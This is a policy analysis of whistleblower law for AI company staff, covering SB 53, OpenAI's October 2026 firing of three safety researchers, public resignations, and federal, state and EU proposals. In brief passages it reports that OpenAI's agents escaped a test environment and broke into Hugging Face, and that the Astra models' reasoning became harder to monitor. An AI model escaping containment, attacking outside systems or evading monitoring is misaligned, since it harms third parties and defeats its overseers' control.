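Employees with a concern usually raise it within their own company first. About three-quarters of SEC whistleblower award recipients had done so, according to *Call on AI Companies* (2025), which launched a campaign by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) for AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies.

In the summer of 2025, AIWI found that only one of the six developers it examined, OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy, and that OpenAI had done so after the outcry over its exit agreements. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, had also found no public policy at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI or the French developer Mistral. The companies said they had internal channels and protected the people who used them, but outsiders could not check whom the policies covered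 or what happened to a report.

AIWI wanted each company to publish its full policy, including who is protected, what they may report, and how investigations work. It also wanted figures on results, such as the number of reports and retaliation complaints, and how much staff trust the process. No major AI company published such figures at the time. Twenty-four organisations backed the campaign, as did Daniel Kokotajlo, Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell, who had all supported the "right to warn" letter a year earlier.

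The request that companies publish their policies is hard to argue with. ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced computer chips, publishes its own, as does Tata Steel, and describing who investigates a complaint reveals nothing useful to a competitor. Employees who can read the policy online also don't have to ask for it. One insider told AIWI that asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable, presumably because people who ask look as if they have something to report.

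The figures would be harder to interpret because personnel complaints would probably far outnumber safety reports. Companies would need to count safety reports separately, which might help colleagues on a small team guess who made them.

SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to give covered employees an anonymous reporting channel and to tell them about their rights. It doesn't require companies to publish the channel's rules or results.

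The law fixed one weakness that AIWI had pointed out. In 2025, an employee who reported that a company had broken its own safety policy generally had no legal protection unless the company's whistleblowing policy gave staff rights they could enforce in court. A large frontier developer must now follow its published framework, so an employee who reports a breach is reporting a violation of law. For concerns that no law covers, employees still depend on the company's promise and on whether a court would enforce it.

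AIWI's interviews with current and former employees suggest that many of them did not know, understand or trust their company's channel for raising concerns. One expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI did not say how many people it interviewed, and those who talk to a whistleblowing charity are probably warier than their colleagues. But if that employee is right, the disputed firings of 2026 are a poor guide to how often companies punish people for speaking up, because someone who misses a promotion or is moved to a duller project may never find out why, and journalists are unlikely to hear about it.

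A published policy is also weak evidence of how a company behaves. AIWI judged only whether the policies were public, and only OpenAI passed.

### The executive who objected to a launch

In January 2026, the month the new protections took effect, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company gave a different reason for firing her, which she denies.

The order of events looks suspicious but is weak evidence of retaliation by itself. Safety executives object to launches as part of their job, so almost any who are fired, for good reasons or bad, will have objected to something recently. Much stronger evidence would be a manager's written complaint about her objection, or a colleague who did what OpenAI accused her of and kept their job. Such evidence usually comes out only in a lawsuit.

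SB 53 may not have covered her objection anyway. Many serious objections to a consumer product involve neither a catastrophic risk nor a breach of the law's transparency duties. For example, an executive who warned that a chatbot would harm teenagers' mental health would struggle to describe a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, would help the executive more if they had told a manager that the launch would break a law. It covers such reports even when making them is part of the employee's job.

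### Three safety researchers and an outside evaluator

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three more members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

Korbak and Balesni worked on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is people's ability to catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. Korbak had investigated why this had become harder with OpenAI's Astra models. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up, and the open letter that more than 1,300 AI employees signed in July used the term.

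After its agents escaped a test environment that month and broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let researchers from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, examine its internal records. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact, and Balesni was also involved in the investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August.

The three researchers stayed silent for a week after the news broke. On 8 October they published a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026), and each described on X what the company had told them.

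| | The reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job; OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and IT had not removed it when she asked |

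In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) write that Wang said she had opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on a shared commitment to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

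The three researchers also denied a rumour that they were the source for an article in *The Information*, a technology news site. The article, published on 1 September, was about the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's latest Astra model.

### What OpenAI says

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". In a 9 October post on X, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), it said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes the company as finding a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. OpenAI also denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

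OpenAI has not said publicly what any of the three fired safety researchers did. It added only that its work required "a high degree of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI's position on METR is especially unclear. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). When Fortune asked, OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not connect the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In Huo's paraphrase, OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that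 contact with evaluators was at least part of the case against some of them. METR declined to comment.

### Misconduct or pretext?

OpenAI cited misconduct, but that gives an outsider almost no evidence of whether it was retaliating, because a company that fires someone for speaking up will almost always give another reason.

Korbak's complaint that OpenAI put nothing in writing is slightly more informative. An employer with a strong case might be expected to set it out, at least to the person it is dismissing. But at-will employers don't have to give a reason, and a cautious lawyer might advise them to say as little as possible. OpenAI may also have wanted to spare the three embarrassment. It praised their contributions and their "willingness to speak up and challenge ideas", even though they had just accused the company of firing them on a pretext.

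In OpenAI's favour, 394 of its employees signed the July letter about pacing, according to Korbak and colleagues. If the company fired people simply for worrying about AI in public, it could have fired any of them. But signing a letter is less risky when hundreds of colleagues also sign, and it is very different from explaining the company's internal records to an outside investigator, which is what the researchers' suspicion is mainly about.

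The timing counts a little against OpenAI. On 12 September Sam Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Within three weeks, OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact. Koch and his co-authors call this plain hypocrisy, because OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly sharing it. But even a company that sincerely welcomes evaluators needs rules about what its staff may share with them, and an employee could break those rules. It is unclear whether Korbak did, because neither what he told METR nor what OpenAI had authorised him to tell it is public.

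Koch founded AIWI, so he has an obvious interest in the subject. He and his co-authors also point out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced it, and that it kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. This is a good reason not to take the company at its word, but it isn't evidence of why the company fired these three people.

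A reasonable person could believe either side based on the public information, and both may be partly right. A manager who already found a researcher troublesome might notice a small rule breach that they would have forgiven in someone else. Retaliation cases often involve mixed motives like these, which is why SB 53 requires only that a report contributed to the dismissal, not that it was the only cause.

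### Would SB 53 reach the case?

Korbak and Balesni were very probably covered employees, because their work was to find out whether models could misbehave undetected. Wang probably was too, as a co-leader of the safety cases programme. It is less clear whether any of them made a protected disclosure.

Talking to METR was not a protected disclosure, because SB 53 does not list private non-profits as recipients. The researchers could argue that METR counted as part of OpenAI while it was working there by invitation. That argument seems unlikely to succeed, because METR's staff were neither the researchers' managers nor covered employees of OpenAI.

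Talking to METR was Korbak's job, which is a good answer to the accusation that he broke the rules, but SB 53 still doesn't recognise METR as a recipient of protected disclosures. If OpenAI fired him purely for telling METR too much, he would probably have no claim under the law, even if everything he told METR was true and important.

The "right to warn" signatories asked for a way to report concerns to an independent organisation with relevant expertise, a description that reasonably fits METR. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 included such a channel.

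The researchers' conversations inside OpenAI are a more promising basis for a legal claim. Their letter describes a workplace where, until recently, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. If one of them told a manager about a serious danger, that conversation could be a protected disclosure, whatever they later said to METR. The researcher would have to identify the conversation and link it to the dismissal, though SB 53's rules of proof would help establish that link.

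A claim would also depend on what the employee warned about. SB 53 does not list being unable to follow a model's reasoning as a harm, so an employee who warned about the decline in monitorability would have to connect it to a harm the law does list, most naturally a model evading its developer's control. The danger would also have to be specific. The employee could not easily say that OpenAI had hidden the problem, because the company's own paper on GPT-6 Astra, as Koch and his co-authors note, describes the model as harder to monitor.

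A warning about autonomous cyberattacks, which SB 53 lists, would be easier to defend. After July, an employee who warned a manager that the agents might attack a more important target than Hugging Face could have cited a recent example.

The outcome for Wang would depend largely on OpenAI's defence. If the company can show that it regularly dismisses people who open an executive's email without permission, it could win even if her views on pacing had annoyed her managers. The defence would look weak if other employees had kept their jobs after making the same mistake, particularly if Wang reported hers herself.

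The open letter can't be the basis for a claim about the firings, because the three employees wrote it after OpenAI had dismissed them. They addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies, which might have been suitable recipients if they had sent it before the firings.

Neither side's account describes a report to any authority, which is perhaps the most important gap in the researchers' legal position. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was already investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and a covered employee who told his office that the company was underestimating the danger would have a much clearer claim than one who had spent months telling METR the same thing. Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer to punish someone because it believes they are about to report a violation, but such a claim would need evidence of what OpenAI's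 managers believed.

No lawsuit or formal complaint by the three appears to be public. People often take months to prepare an employment claim, and many settle before filing one, so the lack of a public filing does not mean the three accept OpenAI's version of events.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late October twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers. Politicians and journalists use that word for anyone who speaks up about a danger, but a California court would apply the statute's narrower test. On the public facts, the three who raised concerns might not pass it.

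### The effect on colleagues and evaluators

In a post on X that Huo quotes, Wang warned other OpenAI employees that anyone who spoke up or cooperated closely with outside evaluators "could be next, without being told why". The letter describes former colleagues as afraid to speak.

This is the researchers' own account, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff from before and after the firings. It is still plausible, because even a justified dismissal can frighten colleagues who see that someone outspoken has gone but can't see the evidence. OpenAI's secrecy about the details makes this worse. If it had told staff precisely which rule each person had broken, the others could have avoided breaking it.

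Korbak and colleagues also complain that procedures were unclear. They write that they acted within the working norms of the time, and that if people can suddenly be fired for conduct that was normal a month earlier, everyone has to guess what is allowed. OpenAI insists that its policies were clear. Both may be accurate, since companies often have strict written rules that everybody on a busy team has stopped following. An employer can then easily fire anyone on that team at any time, for any reason, and truthfully say that the employee broke the rules.

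Written permission would do much to solve this. Before an evaluation starts, the company and the evaluator could agree on which records staff may discuss and whom to ask when unsure, and that nobody will be penalized for answering honestly within those limits. SB 53 doesn't require any of this.

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. The company denied this. On 9 October it said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside safety assessors, according to BNN Bloomberg. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations.

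A contract alone may not be enough for an outside evaluator, who arrives knowing little about a company's systems and relies on its staff to explain which logs matter, which tests failed and where the written account is incomplete. If those staff think a frank answer could get them fired, they will answer only the question asked and volunteer nothing. The evaluator would still have access to the office but would learn much less. The October dismissals therefore matter even to people who would rather rely on independent audits than on whistleblowers.

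### Resigning in public

Other AI employees gave warnings as they left. In one week of February 2026, at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI left publicly, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a two-page, footnoted resignation letter warning that "the world is in peril". Another of the four wrote an opinion piece for the New York Times. Tech Brew presents the departures as ethical protests but acknowledges that the exact reasons varied.

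The resignations that autumn were more openly critical. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The Hugging Face attack had contributed to Coxon's decision to leave, and Huo writes that the resignation drew attention from lawmakers and others outside the field. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports.

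These people are whistleblowers in the everyday sense, but their statements were not protected disclosures under SB 53 or section 1102.5, because neither statute covers disclosures to the public. Neither would have stopped their former employers from suing them if they had published confidential test results.

They mostly didn't need that protection, because someone who has resigned can't be fired and a general opinion about a company reveals no secrets. Former employees mainly have to worry about contracts. Under the exit agreement that OpenAI used until May 2024, a person in Robinson's position could have lost all their vested equity for calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI's decision to stop using that agreement probably did more for people who want to criticise the company as they leave than SB 53 has.

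But people who resign in public have to leave out confidential information, so they can usually offer only conclusions. Robinson's remark about OpenAI's culture may be fair, but it gives an official nothing to investigate. A covered employee who goes to the attorney general can name the test that the company skipped, say who decided to skip it, and describe what the model did the last time someone ran it. The attorney general can then demand the records. However, the public will probably never hear about that report, whereas Coxon's warning reached Congress within weeks.

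An employee can report the details to the state in confidence and then resign with a public statement. Some of the people who left in 2026 may have done this, since nobody outside would know about the report. Reporting before leaving would be safest, because SB 53's definition of a covered employee does not clearly include former staff.

These resignations are not evidence of retaliation either, since Sharma, Coxon and Robinson left by choice, as far as is publicly known. The law can treat a resignation as a dismissal if the employer made the job intolerable, but that is hard to prove, and strong disagreement with a company's direction is not enough. At most, their departures suggest that some well-informed people had lost hope of changing their companies from inside. Employees can lose that hope even when a company listens to their objections, if it then releases the model anyway.

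A safety researcher who resigns or is dismissed can still describe what they saw, but they lose access to whatever the company builds next. Their knowledge goes out of date quickly because the company builds several new models a year, and the colleagues who replace them may never have been very worried.

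## What would federal, other state and European laws add?

SB 53's own protections cover safety staff who warn of a very large disaster or a breach of the act. Federal proposals would cover almost anyone who works for an AI company and warns of a much smaller danger, but Congress does not appear to have enacted any of them by early December 2026.

### Senator Grassley's bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would apply to employers of any size, not only frontier developers. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job, including the product engineer and the freelance red-teamer whom SB 53 leaves out.

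Grassley's bill would let employees report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could also report a security lapse that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. William Saunders told the Senate that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4. An employee could report that weakness under the bill without showing what a thief would do with the model, whereas SB 53 would require the employee to connect it to a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act.

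Grassley's bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the attorney general, any member or committee of Congress, and managers and colleagues with authority to deal with the problem. Lawyers doubt whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority" under SB 53, and the bill's wording would remove that doubt.

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not reached a final decision after 180 days, the employee could take the case to federal court for a jury trial. An employee who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

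The bill allows up to six years to bring the court case, or three from the discovery of the key facts. But complaints to the Labor Department would follow the procedure for airline whistleblowers, which sets a deadline of 90 days, so an employee who waited a year to see a lawyer might already have lost their case.

### What is a "substantial and specific danger"?

Congress first used this phrase in a 1978 law on federal employment and kept it in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. Federal judges consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be.

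Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophic risk for a warning to be protected. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling the Washington Post in 2003 that a busy parkway often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four, and that accidents there had increased. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that the law protected this remark, without requiring that a single crash be expected to cause more than 50 casualties.

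The example from Bullock and Arnold shows how this differs from California's threshold. A model with weak safeguards can carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and do tens of millions of dollars of damage. A safety evaluator tells a federal agency before the company releases the model.

In California, the evaluator is a covered employee and the agency is a permitted recipient, but the danger probably doesn't qualify. Damage of tens of millions of dollars is far below the $1 billion threshold. The evaluator could argue that the loss of power or water might seriously injure more than 50 people. That argument could still fail if a human criminal directed the attack, because SB 53 counts only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight.

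The same report would probably meet the federal employees' standard easily. Weak safeguards make the harm likely, and it would be serious and could happen soon after release. The danger is also specific, since the evaluator can describe the attacks and show the test results.

Grassley's bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to such a danger, rather than reports of the danger itself. The company in the example would say that it had responded by adding safeguards. In a critique also titled *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object that no other federal whistleblower law has this requirement, and that it would let an employer rely on any response, even a cosmetic one. They want Congress to delete the requirement.

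This may slightly overstate the burden on the employee, who would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. The evaluator could meet that test by showing how easily the safeguards fail. But the requirement also creates a timing problem. An employee who tells a manager about a danger on the day they discover it has no inadequate response to report, because the company hasn't had time to respond. If the company fired the employee that afternoon, it could argue that the bill didn't protect the warning, even though this is the most ordinary kind of warning.

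### Where the federal proposals stand

Grassley's bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day he introduced it. A year later, BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, listed seven sponsors and no further action. The letter of support from 22 organisations does not seem to have prompted the committee to act.

In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues praise the amendment for adding contractors, although Grassley's original bill already covered them.

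Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in July over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records another motion on 27 July to begin debate, and POGO, a watchdog group, later described the bill as "almost done". But senators file far more amendments than they adopt, and there is no sign that they adopted this amendment. Negotiators from the House and Senate could still put its wording into the final text.

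The third proposal is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in early June. Its whistleblower section copies most of Grassley's bill, including who is covered, who can receive disclosures and what the remedies are, but doesn't list security lapses separately. It protects the kinds of disclosures listed in the statute for federal employees, including those about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and doesn't add its own definition of danger.

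This avoids the "failure to appropriately respond" problem. It would also extend federal employees' other rights, such as the right to refuse an illegal order. However, Congress wrote that statute for government offices, so a judge would have to work out how terms such as "abuse of authority" apply to a private company. Its list of dangers also omits national security, so an employee with a national security concern would have to present it as a threat to public safety.

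Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as the legislative text for one part of the draft, covering independent audits and transparency reports for large developers. The draft's whistleblower section therefore does not automatically advance with the bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee, with no action since its introduction.

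Any of these proposals that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but they have to start the legislative process again.

Some AI staff may already have federal protection. Gitau and colleagues mention a 2013 law that protects employees of federal contractors who report, among other things, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Several frontier developers sell to the government, so their employees could try to use this law, although a company would probably argue that the danger must relate to the contract. In May 2026 the Senate passed the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would replace "an employee" with "a protected individual" in the equivalent law for defence contractors.

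### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the closest state equivalents of SB 53. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Act does not appear to contain whistleblower protections. SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

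These states' general whistleblower laws already protect reports of a substantial and specific danger, so a special clause for AI staff matters less there than in California. Even if SB 315 adds no retaliation clause, an engineer in Chicago who warns the government about a dangerous model has better protection than a product engineer in San Francisco.

The new acts also create more violations to report. An employee in New York who learns that the company has hidden an incident for longer than 72 hours will be able to report a breach of law without having to argue how dangerous the incident was.

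Grassley's bill would not protect an employee who reports a breach of state AI law, because it covers only reports of federal violations. Gitau and colleagues call this perverse, since states have passed most of the AI laws that an employee might see a company break. They propose extending the bill to cover reports of state AI law violations and reports made to state regulators. The change is small and hard to oppose, except for those who think the state laws should not exist.

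### The European Union

The EU's whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, requires every member state to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. From 2 August 2026, the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act itself. The directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff, and people who work for a company's suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report. To qualify for protection, a person who reports must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true.

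The directive protects only reports of a breach, including conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. Unlike New York's law, it does not protect a report merely because something is dangerous. This is a smaller limitation than it would be in California, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company that knew its model could help someone build a biological weapon, and released it without adequate safeguards, would probably be breaking the law.

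The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises those developers, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025, several months before the legal protection began. People can report anonymously in any official EU language. The tool gives them an encrypted inbox for reading updates and answering the office's questions, so investigators can clarify a report without learning who sent it, which is often difficult with anonymous tips.

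Authorities that receive reports under the directive must also meet deadlines, which Ganz and Koch give as seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give the person substantive feedback. They think the expectation of being ignored is the main deterrent to whistleblowers. California's attorney general has no deadline for responding to a covered employee.

Most frontier AI employees work in the United States, however, and a dismissed engineer in San Francisco could rarely sue under a European country's employment law. Reporting to the EU's AI Office might also increase the engineer's legal risk, because SB 53 does not list the office as a recipient and the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only disclosures to American officials and attorneys. The directive is most useful to staff at European developers such as Mistral and at the European offices of American companies.

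| | Who may report | What they may report | Recipients outside the company | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breach of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities | Injunction and legal fees; lawyers dispute the rest |
| Grassley's bill | Employees and contractors, current and former | Breach of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapse | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Job back, double back pay, damages |
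| Great American AI Act (draft) | Employees and contractors, current and former | Breach of federal law; substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Job back, double back pay, damages |
| New York, section 740 | Employees, including former ones, and contractors | Breach of law; substantial and specific danger | Public bodies, usually after telling a supervisor | Job back, back pay, punitive damages if wilful |
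| EU directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, applicants, former staff | Breach of the AI Act | National authorities, AI Office, sometimes the public | Vary by country; the employer must justify the punishment |

### The White House accord

The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of frontier models, and a voluntary accord with AI companies followed in September. Koch, Turner and Scorah criticised this approach in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*.

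A voluntary promise takes less time than a law. Grassley's bill had been pending for more than a year when the accord appeared. But breaking a voluntary promise is not illegal, so section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who reports the breach, and an employee fired for reporting it can't sue under the accord. The promise would gain legal force in California only if a large developer repeated it in its published framework.

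Voluntary testing also depends on the company telling the government that a model exists. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes Dave Kasten as saying that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for about a month before the government knew about it. No law required Anthropic to tell anyone sooner. Grassley's bill would not necessarily protect an employee who reported the model earlier, because the existence of a powerful model is neither a violation nor a failure to respond to a danger.

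### Trade secrets and national security

All three federal proposals let employees give information to the government but to nobody else outside the company. Bullock and Arnold consider this a sensible way to protect trade secrets.

A company could still reasonably object to the number of recipients. Congress has 535 voting members, and few of their offices are equipped to keep a frontier developer's secrets from foreign spies. A detailed report of a security weakness can show a reader how to exploit it, so the part of Grassley's bill that aims to prevent theft could make theft easier if an employee sent the details to a careless office.

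Supporters can answer that the employee does not have to send the details. A senator needs to know that hundreds of people can copy the model, but does not need to know how, and can refer the matter to an agency with secure systems. People who expect concealment also have a good reason to want Congress on the list, because an employee needs somewhere else to go if an agency has become too friendly with the companies it oversees.

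The bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. Its ban on waivers would defeat a non-disclosure agreement, but trade secret law applies even without a contract, and the existing federal immunity covers only reports of a suspected violation of law. If an employee revealed a trade secret to explain a danger that broke no law, the employer might argue that the disclosure was unlawful and therefore unprotected. Ganz and Koch recommend immunity from civil and criminal liability for every protected disclosure, which would settle the question without widening the list of recipients.

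### Outside evaluators

Grassley's bill protects an independent contractor whom the developer pays. It probably doesn't protect a researcher at an organisation such as METR, which may test a model under an unpaid partnership. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work, and the developer pays this researcher nothing.

Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone a developer has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and covering evaluation organisations as well as individuals. They cite the history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the Labor Department read so narrowly that it dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary and not for the public company itself. Congress amended the law in 2010 to include subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also protected employees of a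 public company's contractors.

A serious argument against this proposal is that it might protect evaluators better but reduce their access. The worst thing a developer can normally do to an unpaid evaluator is stop inviting them, and no federal law requires it to invite them at all. If ending a partnership could lead to a lawsuit, a cautious company might never begin one.

Mandatory audits would largely remove this objection, because a developer could no longer avoid the risk by refusing access. Until audits are required, Congress could protect evaluators against lawsuits and blacklisting without giving them a right to continued access. This compromise would place little burden on developers, and it would let evaluators tell a regulator that a developer had ignored their findings.

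### Forced arbitration

Many American companies require employees to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The federal proposals would stop employers from enforcing this requirement against AI whistleblowers.

Arbitration can benefit both sides because it is often faster than a lawsuit and can keep a technical dispute about an unreleased model private. An employee who wants a quick settlement without publicity might prefer it, and the proposals would still let them choose it after the dispute begins.

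But privacy also hides patterns. If a company fires four safety researchers in a year and each case ends in a confidential hearing, regulators and the researchers' colleagues may not find out what the evidence showed. A public trial would have made the dispute over OpenAI's October dismissals much easier to judge.

Congress can ban forced arbitration of whistleblower claims, which California mostly can't do. The Federal Arbitration Act overrides state laws that treat arbitration agreements less favourably than other contracts, so a ban in SB 53 would have been vulnerable in court. Congress can make an exception to its own statute, as it did for Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower claims in 2010.

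### Rewards, equity and fines

None of the federal proposals offers a cash reward. Bullock and Arnold note that the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers by mid-2025. People who expect AI companies to conceal information might want a similar program for AI, and research on fraud gives them some support. Apart from the problem of funding it, the best argument against a reward is that it would attract weak reports to offices with very few people who can assess them.

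A more modest aim is to make sure whistleblowers don't lose money. Gitau and colleagues warn that "back pay" may not include equity, citing the recent case *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, in which the court held that stock options are not wages. Suppose an Anthropic engineer on about $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, is out of work for a year. If the court counts only the salary, double back pay comes to about $557,000, which just replaces what the engineer lost. If it counts the equity too, double back pay is about $1.1 million. The engineer can't know which amount to expect when deciding whether to report. Congress could remove this uncertainty by adding a few words to the definition.

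Gitau and colleagues also want companies that retaliate to face fines of up to 1% of their worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum would be $50 million, compared with the $10,000 penalty under section 1102.5. They propose prison sentences for managers who retaliate deliberately, and a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation.

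These proposals would probably divide the bill's supporters. A 90-day presumption would help an employee whose manager left no written evidence of a motive, but it would also help someone who filed a report because they expected to be fired the following week. The threat of prison over a disputed dismissal would probably put off people who want routine oversight, since they need the protections to place little burden on honest companies.

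The case for visa help is stronger, since a court award two years later is of limited use to someone who has already had to leave the country. Gitau and colleagues propose letting a foreign worker who suffers retaliation stay and work for up to two years, with extensions while the complaint is pending. Some people might file weak complaints to gain time, but the proposal requires documentary evidence of both the disclosure and what the employer did afterwards.

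### Telling the public

No federal proposal protects employees who go to the press, though the "right to warn" signatories wanted that protection as a last resort. Supporters are unsure how hard to push for it. In their best practice guide of July 2026, Ganz and Koch advised against it because it would be unprecedented in the United States. That same month, they and two co-authors recommended adding it to Grassley's bill.

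Federal law offers a stronger precedent for protecting disclosures to the press than either document suggests. The Whistleblower Protection Act generally protects federal employees who speak to journalists, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release. Chambers had spoken to the Washington Post. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was cutting protection on overnight flights. Protecting private-sector AI employees who speak to the press would give them a right that many civil servants already have.

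The EU directive also protects public disclosure under any of three conditions. A person may go public if they reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action within the time allowed, if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or if an authority is likely to ignore the report or punish them for it. Gitau and colleagues propose similar conditions for the United States and would exclude classified information.

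The case for this exception is that it puts pressure on officials as well as companies. If an employee may lawfully call a newspaper after three months, the regulator has a reason to reply before then.

The case against protecting public disclosure is that publication can't be undone. If an employee is wrong about an imminent danger, the company's secrets have still been exposed, and if the employee is right, criminals could learn from a careless article what the model can do. Publishing air marshals' schedules is dangerous too, but a government can change the schedules afterward, while it can't make people forget how to remove a model's safeguards.

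A narrower rule could protect public disclosure of a danger without protecting disclosure of the technical method. An employee whom the government had ignored could then say publicly that a model had failed its biological weapons test and that the company was releasing it anyway, but could not publish the prompts. The public would lose little information it needs, and the rule would meet the most serious objection.

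### Should a federal law replace the state laws?

Grassley's bill would leave state laws in place. For three years, the Great American AI Act would bar states from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still make and enforce laws of general application and rules about models that companies have already released.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would not override existing state laws such as Illinois's SB 315. This seems to conflict with the draft, which would bar states from keeping such laws in force or passing new ones.

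Transformer makes the best case for accepting the trade. It called the draft "the best, most serious AI safety bill yet", mainly because independent auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate, not just whether it followed its own plan. It cites Anton Leicht's argument that the federal government urgently needs to start building the capacity to oversee AI. A later Congress might produce a better bill, but AI could advance a long way in the meantime.

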